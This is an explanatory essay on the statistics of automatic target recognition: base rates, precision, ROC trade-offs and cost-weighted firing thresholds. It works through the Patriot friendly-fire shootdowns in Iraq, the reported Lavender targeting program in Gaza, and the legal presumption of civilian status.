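# Base rates, abstention and unequal error costs in automatic target recognition

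## What automatic target recognition does and how its errors are counted

Automatic target recognition (ATR) is software that detects objects in sensor data and labels them as kinds of military target or as something else. The data may come from radar, a heat-sensing camera, ordinary video or sonar, and the sensor may be on a satellite, drone, helicopter or missile. Engineers have worked on the problem since at least the early 1960s, when they built devices to find a small image inside a larger one. In *Automatic Target Recognition*, a study for the US Air Force's Scientific Advisory Board, Dougherty (2005) found that only a few systems had entered service after decades of investment. All of them did narrow jobs, such as matching the terrain below a cruise missile to a stored map.

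Armed forces want automatic target recognition software because their sensors collect more than people can look at. At the time of Dougherty's study, the Air Force was using only a small fraction of what its Global Hawk surveillance drone could photograph, because analysts could not have examined the rest.

### From sensor to label

The textbook chapter *Definitions and Performance Measures* describes a typical system with two stages. First, a detector searches the whole image for anything that stands out from the background and lists candidate spots. This stage is crude, and many of the candidates are not targets. Then a classifier examines a small patch of the image around each candidate, discards the patches that look like background, and labels the rest. Engineers use "clutter" to mean things that resemble targets but are not, such as a hot patch of ground or a gap between two trees.

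The label can be coarse or fine. Dudgeon (1998), in *ATR Performance Modeling and Estimation*, a report from MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, gives the usual terms. "Classification" separates broad classes, such as tanks from trucks. "Recognition" separates types, such as the Soviet-designed T-72 tank from the American M1. "Identification" picks out one individual vehicle. But usage varies. *Definitions and Performance Measures* describes a US programme that counted a person on foot as "identified" once the software had established that he was carrying a large weapon rather than timber or a farm tool. A claim that a system identifies targets therefore means little without a stated level of detail. Even a correct type doesn't establish which side a vehicle belongs to, because NATO armies have T-72s too.

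How hard this is depends on the sensor. Synthetic aperture radar builds an image from radio echoes gathered as the aircraft moves, and it works at night and through cloud. Its images are grainy because echoes from neighbouring surfaces interfere, and Dudgeon notes that the grain changes when the viewing angle shifts by only a few degrees. A turned turret, an open hatch or a fuel drum strapped to the back also alters the image. An infrared camera records heat. Parts of a vehicle may glow while the rest matches the temperature of the ground, which breaks up the outline, and exhaust can warm the soil beside it. With visible-light video, the software can use motion between frames, but camouflage paint and shadow make recognition harder. In 2005 the Air Force preferred ordinary cameras on clear days, infrared on clear nights, and radar only when neither would work.

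### Scores, thresholds and the four outcomes

The classifier scores an image patch using what it stored during training. Some systems store templates, which are example images of each target from many angles, and measure how closely the patch matches them. A neural network instead stores numerical weights, which training adjusts until known examples of tanks get high scores for "tank". A score of 0.8 for "tank" can be read as an 80 per cent chance that the object is a tank only if, among other things, the training data resemble the data the system receives in use.

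A score does not flag anything by itself. Someone has to choose a threshold, and the software then flags every object that scores above it. Each object ends up in one of four cells. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a system examines 1,000 objects of which 100 are real targets:

| | Flagged as target | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real target | 90 (correct detections) | 10 (missed detections) | 100 |
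| Not a target | 45 (false alarms) | 855 (correct rejections) | 900 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

This table gives four measures. Sensitivity, which engineers in this field usually call the probability of detection, is the share of real targets that the system flags (90 out of 100, or 90 per cent). The false-positive rate is the share of non-targets that the system flags (45 out of 900, or 5 per cent). Precision is the share of flagged objects that are targets (90 out of 135, or about 67 per cent). Accuracy is the share of all objects that the system classifies correctly (945 out of 1,000, or 94.5 per cent).

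These four measures serve different purposes, and it is easy to quote the wrong one. An officer deciding whether to believe a flag on a screen needs the precision. Sensitivity and the false-positive rate each use a single row of the table, so they do not change when targets become rarer, provided the kinds of object stay the same. Precision uses both rows and falls as targets become rarer. Accuracy is the least useful of the four here, because software that never flagged anything would score 90 per cent on this table.

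Moving the threshold trades one error for the other. Dougherty gives the example of picking boys out of a crowd of boys and girls by height alone. A threshold of 6 feet 3 inches catches 5 per cent of the boys and none of the girls. Lowering it to 6 feet 1 inch catches 20 per cent of the boys but also 1 per cent of the girls. The lowest threshold catches 99 per cent of the boys and 90 per cent of the girls. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots these pairs, with the false-positive rate (the share of girls caught) on the horizontal axis and sensitivity (the share of boys caught) on the vertical axis. Its name dates from the early days of radar.

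Changing the threshold only moves the system along its curve. Getting a better curve takes a better sensor, a better algorithm or an easier scene, but an easier scene improves the curve without improving the system. If the boys came from the basketball team and the girls from the gymnastics team, the curve would be much better even though the tape measure was the same. A ROC curve describes one system on one set of test data. *Definitions and Performance Measures* warns that a threshold that gave a certain performance in testing may not give the same performance on new data. A sensitivity figure is worthless without the corresponding false alarm figure, since a system can reach 100 per cent sensitivity by flagging every pixel.

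### False alarms per square kilometre

Computing a false-positive rate requires knowing how many non-targets the system examined. That number is easy to count for a fixed set of image patches but close to meaningless for a landscape. Engineers therefore count false alarms per unit of area or time, as Dudgeon explains. For a camera that looks forward towards the horizon, where the area of ground in view has no clear limit, they count per square degree of the field of view, and for some other purposes per image frame.

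Each unit of false alarm rate needs its own counting rules. In video, a single rock mistaken for a target can count as 30 false alarms a second or as one in total, depending on what the testers agreed beforehand. Very low rates are also nearly impossible to verify. According to *Definitions and Performance Measures*, to confirm a rate of 0.001 false alarms per square kilometre, testers would have to establish what was on the ground across an area nearly the size of Connecticut.

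These units are useful because they convert directly into workload. Dougherty reports independent tests of several developers' algorithms on radar images with a resolution of 30 centimetres. With the threshold set to catch 90 per cent of targets, clutter produced about one false alarm per square kilometre. One of the study's worked examples assumes an aircraft that searches 4,000 square kilometres an hour, which would give analysts about 4,000 false alarms an hour, or more than one a second. A stricter threshold cut the rate to 0.02 per square kilometre, or 80 an hour, but missed half the targets.

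Those alarms came from clutter alone. The testers also tried the algorithms on vehicles that were not on the target list, and the results were much worse. At the 90 per cent setting, the algorithms labelled half of these vehicles as targets, and 90 per cent of those that were about the right size. The stricter threshold reduced the overall figure to 10 per cent. Dougherty took this as a warning against autonomous use near civilians or friendly troops, and added that most testing at the time did not examine the problem. The algorithms are more than twenty years old, so their scores are not a reliable measure of current software. But a system can still have a low rate of false alarms per square kilometre because most square kilometres are empty, and be bad at telling a lorry from a missile launcher.

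### Who acts on the label

The consequences of a false alarm depend on the steps between the software's label and the firing of a weapon. In aided target recognition, the software draws an operator's attention to a spot in the image, and the operator looks and decides. Most ATR has been aided. Decision-support systems are a broader category of software that proposes targets or information to a human, who decides. They may combine ATR labels with intercepted communications, maps and intelligence reports. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and engages targets without a further human decision. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) quotes the US definition, which also includes weapons that an operator supervises and can override, as long as they need no further input to fire.

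Suppose the software labels a bus as a missile launcher. With aided recognition, the operator can see the picture of the bus and may notice the error. With a decision-support system, the bus may appear as an entry in a list, read by someone who has not seen the picture. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, Blanchard and Bruun (2025) call the risk in decision support indirect, because harm follows only if a human both believes the false label and acts on it. With an autonomous weapon the risk is direct, because the weapon attacks the bus unless something stops it. The main safeguard in decision support is users' ability to challenge or disregard what the software proposes. For autonomous weapons, much of the control has to come earlier, through limits on the types of target,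 the area and the duration, though a supervisor may also be able to stop an attack.

The same weapon system can belong to both categories. The Patriot air-defence missile system has a manual mode, in which the operator decides whether to engage, and an "auto-fire" mode, in which the system engages by itself. Blanchard and Bruun conclude that the category can depend more on configuration, orders and rules of engagement than on the hardware. The terms are still disputed, and Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, argues for updating the US definitions. Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, points out that no US directive requires a "human in the loop", although this is the rule people most often attribute to US policy. The Department of Defense's 2023 directive, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, governs both autonomous and semi-autonomous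 weapons, including guided munitions that can select targets automatically.

Air defence is the oldest case for letting a machine fire without waiting for a human decision, because incoming missiles may leave no time for one. The 2012 Department of Defense directive, replaced in 2023, allowed human-supervised autonomous weapons to defend bases and manned vehicles against attacks too fast or too numerous for operators to handle, but not to select people as targets.

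Terminal guidance is a more modest use, in which a human chooses the target and software in the missile or drone finds it again and steers the last stretch of the flight. Russian and Ukrainian forces both fly attack drones that work this way, partly because jamming can cut the pilot's radio link. Dougherty judged terminal guidance to be well within reach in 2005, when fully autonomous targeting was not. Terminal guidance is easier because a human has already narrowed the search to a small area. Little in that area can cause a false alarm, so the designers can choose a point on the ROC curve with a low threshold.

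The Maven Smart System is a decision-support system that Palantir builds for the US military. It grew out of Project Maven, which began in 2017 as an effort to search drone video with computer vision (Klare, 2026, *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*). The system now combines object detection in drone video and satellite images with radar signals, electronic communications, troop records and supply data, and shows commanders the result on a single screen. They can pick a target there and receive options for attacking it, including the unit, the munition and the line of approach. Since late 2024 commanders have also been able to use a commercial language model within the system to list and rank targets.

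Maven had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September, according to a Pentagon official quoted in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the Corps opened the system to authorised personnel at every level in October. The ceiling on Palantir's contract is nearly $1.3 billion through 2029. Maven's largest known use so far is the American air campaign against Iran that began in February 2026. Another official said at the conference Harper covered that the system had helped US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day. Klare writes that human officers are supposed to review every target before a strike. Many staffs work in parallel, so the daily figure does not show how long each review took.

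## Base rates: why most alarms can be false when targets are rare

In the example with 1,000 objects, one in ten was a target and precision was 67 per cent. Targets are usually rarer than that. The base rate is the share of real targets among the objects a system examines. When it is low, most alarms can be false even if the software is good.

Suppose a drone's software examines 10,000 vehicles on the roads of a district, and 10 of them are missile launchers. The software has a sensitivity of 95 per cent and a false-positive rate of 2 per cent. On average it flags 9.5 of the launchers. It also flags 2 per cent of the 9,990 other vehicles, which is about 200. The analyst gets a list of about 209 vehicles, of which only about one in 22 is a launcher, a precision of about 4.5 per cent.

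*Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025), a study of how people rely on AI advice, gives the standard medical example of the base-rate problem. Mammograms detect 80 per cent of breast cancers and correctly clear 90 per cent of women who have none. But only 1 per cent of the women screened have breast cancer, so only about 7 per cent of those with a positive result do. Most people expect a much higher figure, and physicians often confuse it with the test's sensitivity, which is the share of cancers it detects. The same problem affects software that detects intruders on computer networks. Stefan Axelsson warned its designers about base rates in 2000, but *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (Erbacher, 2022) found that the field still had no clear idea of how low the false alarm rate must be.

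### Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule puts this counting into a formula. Let π be the base rate, s the sensitivity and q the false-positive rate. Then:

precision = sπ / (sπ + q(1 − π))

The probability that a flagged vehicle is a launcher is the share of all vehicles that are flagged launchers divided by the share of all vehicles that are flagged, rightly or wrongly. Here that is 0.00095 / (0.00095 + 0.01998), or 4.5 per cent.

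The same rule is easier to use with odds, which compare the number of cases for with the number against. Before the software runs, the odds that a given vehicle is a launcher are 10 to 9,990, or 1 to 999. A flag multiplies those odds by the likelihood ratio, s/q, which is how many times likelier a target is to get a flag than a non-target:

odds after a flag = odds before × s/q

The likelihood ratio here is 0.95/0.02, or 47.5. Multiplying the prior odds of 1 to 999 by this ratio gives 47.5 to 999, about 1 to 21. The flag is strong evidence, but the vehicle is still probably not a launcher because the odds started so low.

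Better sensitivity would hardly help. If the software caught all ten launchers, precision would rise only to 4.8 per cent. The false-positive rate has to fall, and the odds form shows how far. Pollanen (2026), in *The Likelihood Ratio Wall*, turns the rule around to find the likelihood ratio that a precision of α requires:

s/q ≥ α/(1 − α) × (1 − π)/π

For a precision of 95 per cent, the sensitivity must be 19 × 999, or about 19,000, times the false-positive rate. With sensitivity still at 95 per cent, the false-positive rate must be about 1 in 20,000, which is 400 times lower than 2 per cent. The software would then produce, on average, half a false alarm for every 9.5 correct ones. A stricter threshold can achieve some of this reduction, but it also causes the software to miss more targets, as happened in Dougherty's radar tests.

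Pollanen studies the tools that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will commit violence if released. At a base rate of 3 per cent, a "high risk" label needs a likelihood ratio of about 32 to be right half the time, and published evidence suggests that existing tools reach 2 to 6. The bound applies to any method of flagging cases, including human judgement. Rescaling the scores doesn't avoid it, because the same cases stay above the threshold.

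In the table, the software's sensitivity is always 95 per cent and its false-positive rate is always 2 per cent. Only the number of launchers among the 10,000 vehicles changes.

| Launchers among 10,000 vehicles | Precision of a flag | False-positive rate needed for 95 per cent precision |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 98 per cent | 1 in 20 |
| 1,000 | 84 per cent | 1 in 180 |
| 100 | 32 per cent | 1 in 2,000 |
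| 10 | 4.5 per cent | 1 in 20,000 |
| 1 | 0.5 per cent | 1 in 200,000 |

### Patriot in Iraq, 2003

The invasion of Iraq is a real case with similar numbers. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, reviewed how the Patriot air-defence system performed there. The coalition deployed about 60 Patriot fire units, each with its own radar and launchers. In 30 days, nine Iraqi ballistic missiles threatened the areas that Patriot was defending, while coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 for every missile.

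Patriot crews engaged all nine missiles. The Board counted eight of those engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable success. But American crews also shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen. The system had classified one, a British Tornado, as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and the other, a US Navy F/A-18, as a ballistic missile. In a US Army Research Laboratory report, *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, Hawley (2007) counts 11 engagements by US units. Two of them, or 18 per cent, were against friendly aircraft, a rate that Hawley calls unacceptable.

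Dividing the same two errors by sorties instead gives a rate of about 1 in 20,000. Both figures are correct, and Bayes' rule connects them. Patriot fired at every incoming missile and at about one in 20,500 friendly sorties, so the likelihood ratio was about 20,500. The starting odds were 9 missiles to 41,000 sorties. Multiplying these odds by the likelihood ratio gives 9 to 2, or a precision of 82 per cent. The same error rate would have given the launcher search 95 per cent precision. Patriot's precision was lower because real targets were more than four times rarer in the Iraqi sky than on the imaginary roads. To reach 95 per cent, Patriot would have needed an error rate of about 1 in 87,000 sorties.

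The Board preferred a third denominator, the number of times a fire unit observed a friendly aircraft. Sixty fire units watching 41,000 flights could have made millions of these observations, so the error rate per observation was around one in a million. An engineer might be proud of that rate, but a pilot would care more about the rate per sortie, which comes to a risk of about 1 in 700 over 30 sorties. The officer at the screen needs the error rate per engagement.

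These rates are all imprecise because they rest on two events. A 95 per cent confidence interval for the 18 per cent figure runs from about 2 to 52 per cent. The perfect score against missiles also depends on which missiles are counted. The Arms Control Association's *Army Report Details Patriot Record in Iraq War* notes that the Army did not fully explain why Patriot failed to target several other missiles that Iraq fired at US forces and Kuwait.

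### What "90 per cent accuracy" could mean

People often quote a single accuracy figure for a targeting system without saying what it measures. One example appears in +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), an investigation with the news site Local Call based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. The sources described a program called Lavender that scored most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents from 1 to 100 by how likely they were to be militants. Officers set a threshold, and at its peak the program marked 37,000 people as potential targets. About two weeks into the war, according to the sources, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred marked people by hand and found "90 percent accuracy", and the army then approved sweeping use of the system.

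The table shows what the figure would imply under different interpretations. It assumes, only for the arithmetic, that 40,000 of the 2.3 million residents were militants.

| What the 90 per cent measures | What would follow |
|---|---|
| Precision: the share of marked people who were militants | 3,700 of the 37,000 marked people were not militants |
| Sensitivity: the share of militants whom the program marked | 1,000 marked people were not militants, but 19,000 if Gaza had only 20,000 militants |
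| Accuracy over all residents | 230,000 people wrongly classified, which is impossible with 37,000 marked people and 40,000 militants |
| The rate of correct answers for militants and non-militants alike | The program would have marked 262,000 people, 226,000 of them not militants |
| Agreement with the analysts who did the check | The number of errors depends on how often the analysts were wrong |

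The reported method fits precision best, because the staff sampled people whom the program had already marked. Such a sample cannot be used to estimate sensitivity or accuracy over all residents. Ynetnews relays a similar Guardian account, in which staff randomly sampled the program's predictions and confirmed them. If the figure is a precision, it already includes the base rate, so it would be a mistake to apply the 10 per cent error to the whole population of Gaza.

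Even if the figure is read as precision, it has weaknesses. Sampling error is the smallest, at about three percentage points either way for a sample of 300. The checkers' definition of a correct result is a bigger problem. They were checking "affiliation with Hamas", according to +972 Magazine, and a source who had worked with the team that trained Lavender said the training data included civil defence workers. If a fifth of the people counted as correct were such civilians, 72 per cent of those marked would be militants.

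This is harder to settle because of how the program seems to have been trained. Human Rights Watch (2024) believes that Lavender, or a tool built on the same technology, uses "positive unlabeled learning". The algorithm starts with people the military already suspects and searches an unlabelled population for similar people. Much of the data is therefore unconfirmed, and analysts checking a marked person may have had only other suspicions to check against.

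The threshold also varied. A senior officer told +972 Magazine that on days without enough targets "we attacked at a lower threshold", which added people with weaker scores. Suppose 90 per cent of the first 15,000 people marked were militants, but only half of the next 22,000. Precision for the whole list would then be 66 per cent, and the original sample would not have shown the drop. The same officer said most of Lavender's mistakes happened when a militant had given his phone to a son, a brother or someone else. A check of whether the named person belonged to Hamas could easily miss such an error.

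The Israeli military disputed this account in its reply to the Guardian, denying that it uses any AI system that identifies terrorists or predicts who is one. It described the system as "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of confirmed operatives eligible to attack. It wrote that analysts must examine each target independently. If they do, the strikes would be more precise than the list, because the analysts would remove some of the errors. +972 Magazine's sources said that for junior militants this examination took about 20 seconds and established only that the target was a man.

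The denial is hard to reconcile with a February 2023 presentation, cited by Human Rights Watch, in which the head of AI at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, described a machine-learning tool "for finding new terrorists". The presentation shows that such a tool existed, but not how the army used it after October 2023 or how often it was right. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, a commentary from a British defence think tank, concludes that outsiders cannot fully test the claims without access to the systems. The best-supported reading is that about one in ten people marked at one threshold early in the war was not affiliated with Hamas, according to the army's own check.

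### Narrowing the search first

In practice, an intercepted call or an informant's tip may narrow the search first, so that the software scans places where targets are likely rather than 10,000 arbitrary vehicles. Suppose a tip leads the drone to a depot with 100 vehicles, 5 of them launchers. The odds that a vehicle is a launcher are now 5 to 95 before the software flags it, and the same likelihood ratio of 47.5 raises them to 2.5 to 1. Precision rises from 4.5 to 71 per cent with no change to the software.

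The gain depends on the tip being right. If the depot holds no launchers, the software will still flag about two vehicles, and all the flags will be false. The tip must also be separate evidence. If an analyst chose the depot because of a shape in a drone image, and the software then flags the same shape in the same image, the flag adds little.

Narrowing the search can also raise the software's false-positive rate, because the other vehicles in a military depot are fuel tankers and heavy lorries, which resemble launchers much more than family cars do. If the rate there is 10 per cent instead of 2, precision drops to 33 per cent. With the rates from Dougherty's tests on unlisted vehicles, 90 per cent for detection and 50 per cent for false positives, the likelihood ratio is only 1.8, and precision in this depot would be about 9 per cent.

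The objection does not apply to every system either. +972 Magazine reported that Lavender scored almost everyone in Gaza, so it was screening a population in which targets were rare.

### Repeated looks and shared errors

Another way to overcome a low base rate is to look again. If the errors in each look are independent, the likelihood ratios multiply. Two flags from the launcher software multiply the odds by 47.5 × 47.5, or about 2,256, which raises precision from 4.5 to 69 per cent. A third raises it to 99 per cent.

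Different views of the same object can supply some of this independence. *Pseudo-Zernike Based Multi-Pass Automatic Target Recognition From Multi-Channel SAR* (2014) tested an algorithm that combines radar images taken from several angles, and adding angles improved its performance in every case analysed. But more views do not help to separate two objects that look alike from every angle. With three sensors viewing the target from widely spaced angles, the algorithm still labelled 155 of 716 examples of one class as another.

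Even a few such objects make it wrong to multiply the false-positive rates of successive looks. Suppose that 10 of the 9,990 non-targets are lorries on the same chassis as the launcher, and the software flags them every time. Its errors on the other non-targets are independent from look to look, and the overall false-positive rate for a single look is still 2 per cent. The table shows the precision when the system requires a flag on every look.

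| Looks | Launchers still flagged | Precision, all errors independent | Precision, ten constant look-alikes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.5 | 4.5 per cent | 4.5 per cent |
| 2 | 9.0 | 69 per cent | 40 per cent |
| 3 | 8.6 | 99 per cent | 46 per cent |
| 4 | 8.1 | over 99.9 per cent | 45 per cent |

The second look removes most of the random errors. After that only the ten lorries are left, and further looks will not remove them. The fourth look makes things slightly worse because it loses some launchers but no lorries. A test with a single look could not distinguish the two situations, since both start at 4.5 per cent.

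*Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) shows the same effect for witnesses at a police line-up. In its model, a witness picks out a guilty suspect 52 per cent of the time and an innocent one 13 per cent of the time. The model also includes a 1 per cent chance that the police ran the line-up badly, in which case every witness is 90 per cent likely to pick the suspect, guilty or not. If guilt and innocence start out equally likely, no number of unanimous witnesses can raise the probability of guilt to 95 per cent. Honest witnesses disagree fairly often, so a long run of agreement is evidence that something was wrong with the line-up.

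Something similar happened to the F/A-18, according to the military inquiry summarised in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). One Patriot battery reported the jet as an Iraqi missile, the command centre assigned its flight path a missile track, and seconds later another battery also took it for a missile. The agreement made the operators "increasingly confident", and the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles. But both batteries used the same kind of radar and software, and the command centre had already received a report of a missile, so the three judgements did not justify as much confidence as independent ones would have.

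The physicist Theodore Postol suggests a more direct common cause in *An Informed Guess About Why Patriot Fired Upon Friendly Aircraft*. He argues that when two similar radars track one aircraft, a pulse from one can bounce off the aircraft and reach the other, creating a false target that seems to move like a ballistic missile. If this happened, the extra radar would have helped cause the error it appeared to confirm. Postol offers this only as a hypothesis. MIT Technology Review's *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005) quotes another analyst, John Pike, as saying that the Army had never planned to operate so many batteries so close together.

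A separate check should have protected the Tornado. Patriot sends a coded radio signal, which a friendly aircraft's transponder answers and an enemy missile never does. But American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that the Tornado's transponder had failed, and the Defense Science Board found that the identification system "performed very poorly" in general. If one friendly aircraft in ten fails to answer, a missing reply multiplies the odds that the target is a missile by only ten. Sending the signal again adds no evidence if the transponder is broken.

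Systems that score people often combine hundreds of weak signs instead of a few strong ones. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (Pollanen, 2025) shows how misleading this can be. Suppose a system tracks 1,000 attributes, each of which an innocent person has a 0.5 per cent chance of matching, and flags anyone who matches at least 15. The chance of matching 15 attributes chosen in advance is about 1 in 3 × 10³⁴. But the system accepts any 15, so in a city of a million innocent people it would flag about 226 of them. If the city also had 100 real targets and the system caught them all, fewer than a third of its flags would be correct.

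Pollanen first assumes that the attributes are independent, then shows that correlated attributes provide fewer separate pieces of evidence than there are attributes. In a 2021 book on target machines, the commander of Unit 8200 proposed signs that included changing phones every few months and changing addresses often. A family displaced by war may do both because of the displacement, so the two signs may not be separate evidence.

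### Which population counts

All these calculations need a base rate, which is usually unknown in the field. Test data are a poor guide to it, because testers include plenty of targets to measure sensitivity. If half the vehicles in a test were launchers, the software in the example would have a precision of 98 per cent.

The base rate also depends on which objects count as examined. The 41,000 sorties over Iraq presumably include many that never came within range of a Patriot radar, and leaving those out would raise both the base rate of missiles and the error rate per flight. Accuracy also varied with the supposed type of target. All nine real targets were ballistic missiles, and American crews were right nine of the ten times they fired at a supposed ballistic missile. The only supposed anti-radiation missile they fired at was the Tornado.

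For Lavender, 3,700 wrongly marked people would be about 1 in 600 of Gaza's non-militants, assuming 40,000 militants. But the army assumed that women did not serve in the military wings. If the real candidates were 500,000 men, the same 3,700 errors would be about 1 in 125 of the non-militants among them. The precision is 90 per cent either way, but the false-positive rate is about a fifth as high if the population includes people whom nobody would have suspected.

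Base rates also change during a campaign, partly because strikes destroy targets. Once an air force has destroyed five of the ten launchers, the same software searching the same roads has a precision of about 2.3 per cent. If commanders respond to the shortage of targets by lowering the threshold, as +972 Magazine's source described, precision falls further.

It is tempting to estimate the base rate from the flags themselves. If the software flags 2.09 per cent of vehicles, and 2 per cent is the false-positive rate, the rest must come from real targets. The algebra is simple:

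π = (share flagged − q) / (s − q)

With the correct values, this gives 10 launchers among 10,000 vehicles. But when targets are this rare, a tiny error in the measured false-positive rate can change the estimate by more than the true number of targets. If the true rate is 2 per cent and the tester measures 1.9, the formula gives about 21 launchers. If the tester measures 2.1, the result is below zero.

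A more reliable method is to take a random sample of flagged objects and find out what each one is. This estimates precision directly, without requiring the base rate, and the reported Lavender check was meant to do the same. The method requires a way to identify the objects that doesn't rely on the evidence behind the flag. A new sample is needed whenever the threshold, the area or the number of remaining targets changes.

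## Unequal error costs: how sure one must be before firing

Whether to fire at a flagged vehicle depends both on the probability that it is a launcher and on how much harm each kind of mistake would do. A doctor may prescribe a harmless pill on a weak suspicion but needs much stronger evidence before amputating a leg.

Let W be the cost of a wrongful engagement, which means using force on something that was not a lawful or intended target. Let M be the cost of a missed target, a real one that nobody engaged. Both costs count only the extra loss compared with the right decision, so a correct strike and a correct decision to hold fire each cost zero. If p is the probability that the object is a real target, firing has an expected cost of (1 − p)W, and holding fire has an expected cost of pM. Firing is the cheaper choice when pM is larger than (1 − p)W, which rearranges to:

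p > W/(W + M)

The probability threshold for firing depends only on the ratio of the two error costs. If a wrongful engagement is as bad as a miss, the threshold is 50 per cent. If it is nine times as bad, the threshold is 90 per cent, and if it is 99 times as bad, 99 per cent. Equivalently, the odds that the object is a target must exceed W/M, the cost of a wrongful engagement divided by the cost of a miss. This rule assumes that the only choices are to fire or not. A system that can also wait or ask a human has a third option with its own cost.

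### Joining the costs to the base rate

Combining this threshold with the odds form of Bayes' rule shows how strong the evidence must be:

likelihood ratio > (W/M) × (1 − π)/π

| Cost ratio W/M | Probability needed | Likelihood ratio needed, 1 target in 10 objects | Likelihood ratio needed, 1 target in 1,000 objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 per cent | 9 | 999 |
| 9 | 90 per cent | 81 | about 9,000 |
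| 99 | 99 per cent | 891 | about 99,000 |

A flag from the launcher-hunting software had a likelihood ratio of 47.5, and Patriot's record in Iraq implied a ratio of about 20,500. Both are well below 99,000. Software with 95 per cent sensitivity would reach 99,000 only if it flagged no more than about one non-target in 104,000.

The threshold applies to each object separately, whereas precision is an average over everything flagged. Suppose a list holds 100 vehicles, of which 80 have a 99.5 per cent chance of being launchers and 20 have a 70 per cent chance. On average, 93.6 per cent of the list will be launchers. A commander who counts a wrongful strike as nine times worse than a miss needs a 90 per cent chance for each vehicle, but might mistakenly approve the whole list because its average is above 90. Striking the weaker 20 would hit about 14 launchers and 6 other vehicles. The 6 wrongful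 strikes would be as bad as 54 misses, while the strikes would prevent only 14.

### Capping the false alarms instead

Many engineers would rather not put a number on the harm of a wrongful death. In 1933, the statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson supplied a method that doesn't require one. The designer caps the false-positive rate, then looks for the rule that detects the most targets within that cap. Neyman and Pearson proved that the best rule flags every object whose likelihood ratio exceeds a constant determined by the cap.

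So the two methods produce the same kind of rule and differ only in where the constant comes from. An invented example shows how much their results can differ. Suppose non-target scores follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and target scores follow one with mean 4 and the same standard deviation. The system examines a million objects, of which 1,000 are targets.

| Rule | Targets engaged | Non-targets engaged |
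|---|---|---|
| False-positive rate capped at 1 in 1,000 | about 820 | about 1,000 |
| Cost ratio of 99 | about 190 | about 0.5 |

More than half of the objects engaged under a cap of 1 in 1,000 are not targets, even though the cap sounds strict. The weakest object that passes has a likelihood ratio of 78, which at this base rate gives it a 7 per cent chance of being a target. Firing at it makes sense only if a wrongful engagement is less than about a thirteenth as bad as a miss. Hardly anyone who chose that cap would defend that weighting. If half the objects were targets, the same cap would imply that a wrongful engagement is 78 times as bad as a miss.

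The cap on the false-alarm rate therefore implies a relative weight for false alarms and missed targets, and that weight changes with the base rate. The cap also doesn't limit the number of people harmed, since a rate of one error per thousand objects allows one error in a search of a thousand objects and a thousand errors in a search of a million. Its advantage is that testers can check whether a system meets it without knowing the base rate.

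Naming a cost ratio, by contrast, makes the judgement explicit, but applying it requires a base rate that may be little more than a guess. A single W also gives the same cost to hitting an empty lorry and a full school bus, unless someone sets a separate cost for each. Under the rule in the example, the system lets four in five targets go. A commander who finds that intolerable may be tempted to revise the ratio until the system fires more often, but the remedy is a better sensor or a narrower search.

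### The rule of doubt

Armed forces usually describe the required certainty in words rather than as a ratio, and the law of armed conflict limits what those words can mean. The main text is Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Article 50(1) requires an attacker to treat a person as a civilian "in case of doubt". Article 52(3) does the same for things normally used by civilians, such as houses, schools and places of worship, when there is doubt about whether the enemy is using them for military action.

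Read literally, the presumption of civilian status would rule out an attack if there were any doubt, which sets the threshold at 100 per cent. Few lawyers read it that way. In *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting*, the military lawyers Schmitt and Schauss (2019) reviewed the drafting records and found that the delegates never settled how much doubt should rule out an attack. The delegates rejected a proposal from Belgium and the United Kingdom to end the presumption once there were reasonable grounds to think the person was about to commit a hostile act.

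States and experts have since filled the gap in different ways. Under the British manual, the presumption applies only in cases of "substantial doubt" and does not override a commander's duty to protect the troops. A group of experts on air warfare defined the relevant doubt as whatever would make a reasonable attacker hold back, which is nearly circular. There is wide agreement that, at a minimum, an attacker may not act on speculation.

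The treaty binds 174 states, but not the United States. Until 2023 the Pentagon's *Law of War Manual* denied that any legal presumption of civilian status existed, but the revised manual reverses this. In Just Security's *Department of Defense Issues Update to DoD Law of War Manual*, the Pentagon's top lawyer, Caroline Krass, described a legal duty to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates otherwise. The manual still permits an attack despite "some doubt" if the commander acts in good faith and takes feasible steps to verify the target. In Articles of War's *2023 DoD Manual Revision* (2023), Schmitt welcomed the change but conceded that the word "presumption" might make troops too cautious.

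### What "reasonable certainty" requires now

American forces use a working standard called "positive identification", which the Joint Chiefs of Staff define as a "reasonable certainty" that the object of attack is a legitimate military target. The definition gives no numerical threshold. According to Just Security's *“Reasonable Certainty” vs “Near Certainty” in Military Targeting*, "reasonable certainty" can mean anything from clear and convincing evidence to something close to proof beyond reasonable doubt. The article quotes John Merriam, an Army lawyer, who argues that what is reasonable may approach certainty for a senior headquarters with ample intelligence and time. An infantry officer with seconds to decide may reasonably act on much less.

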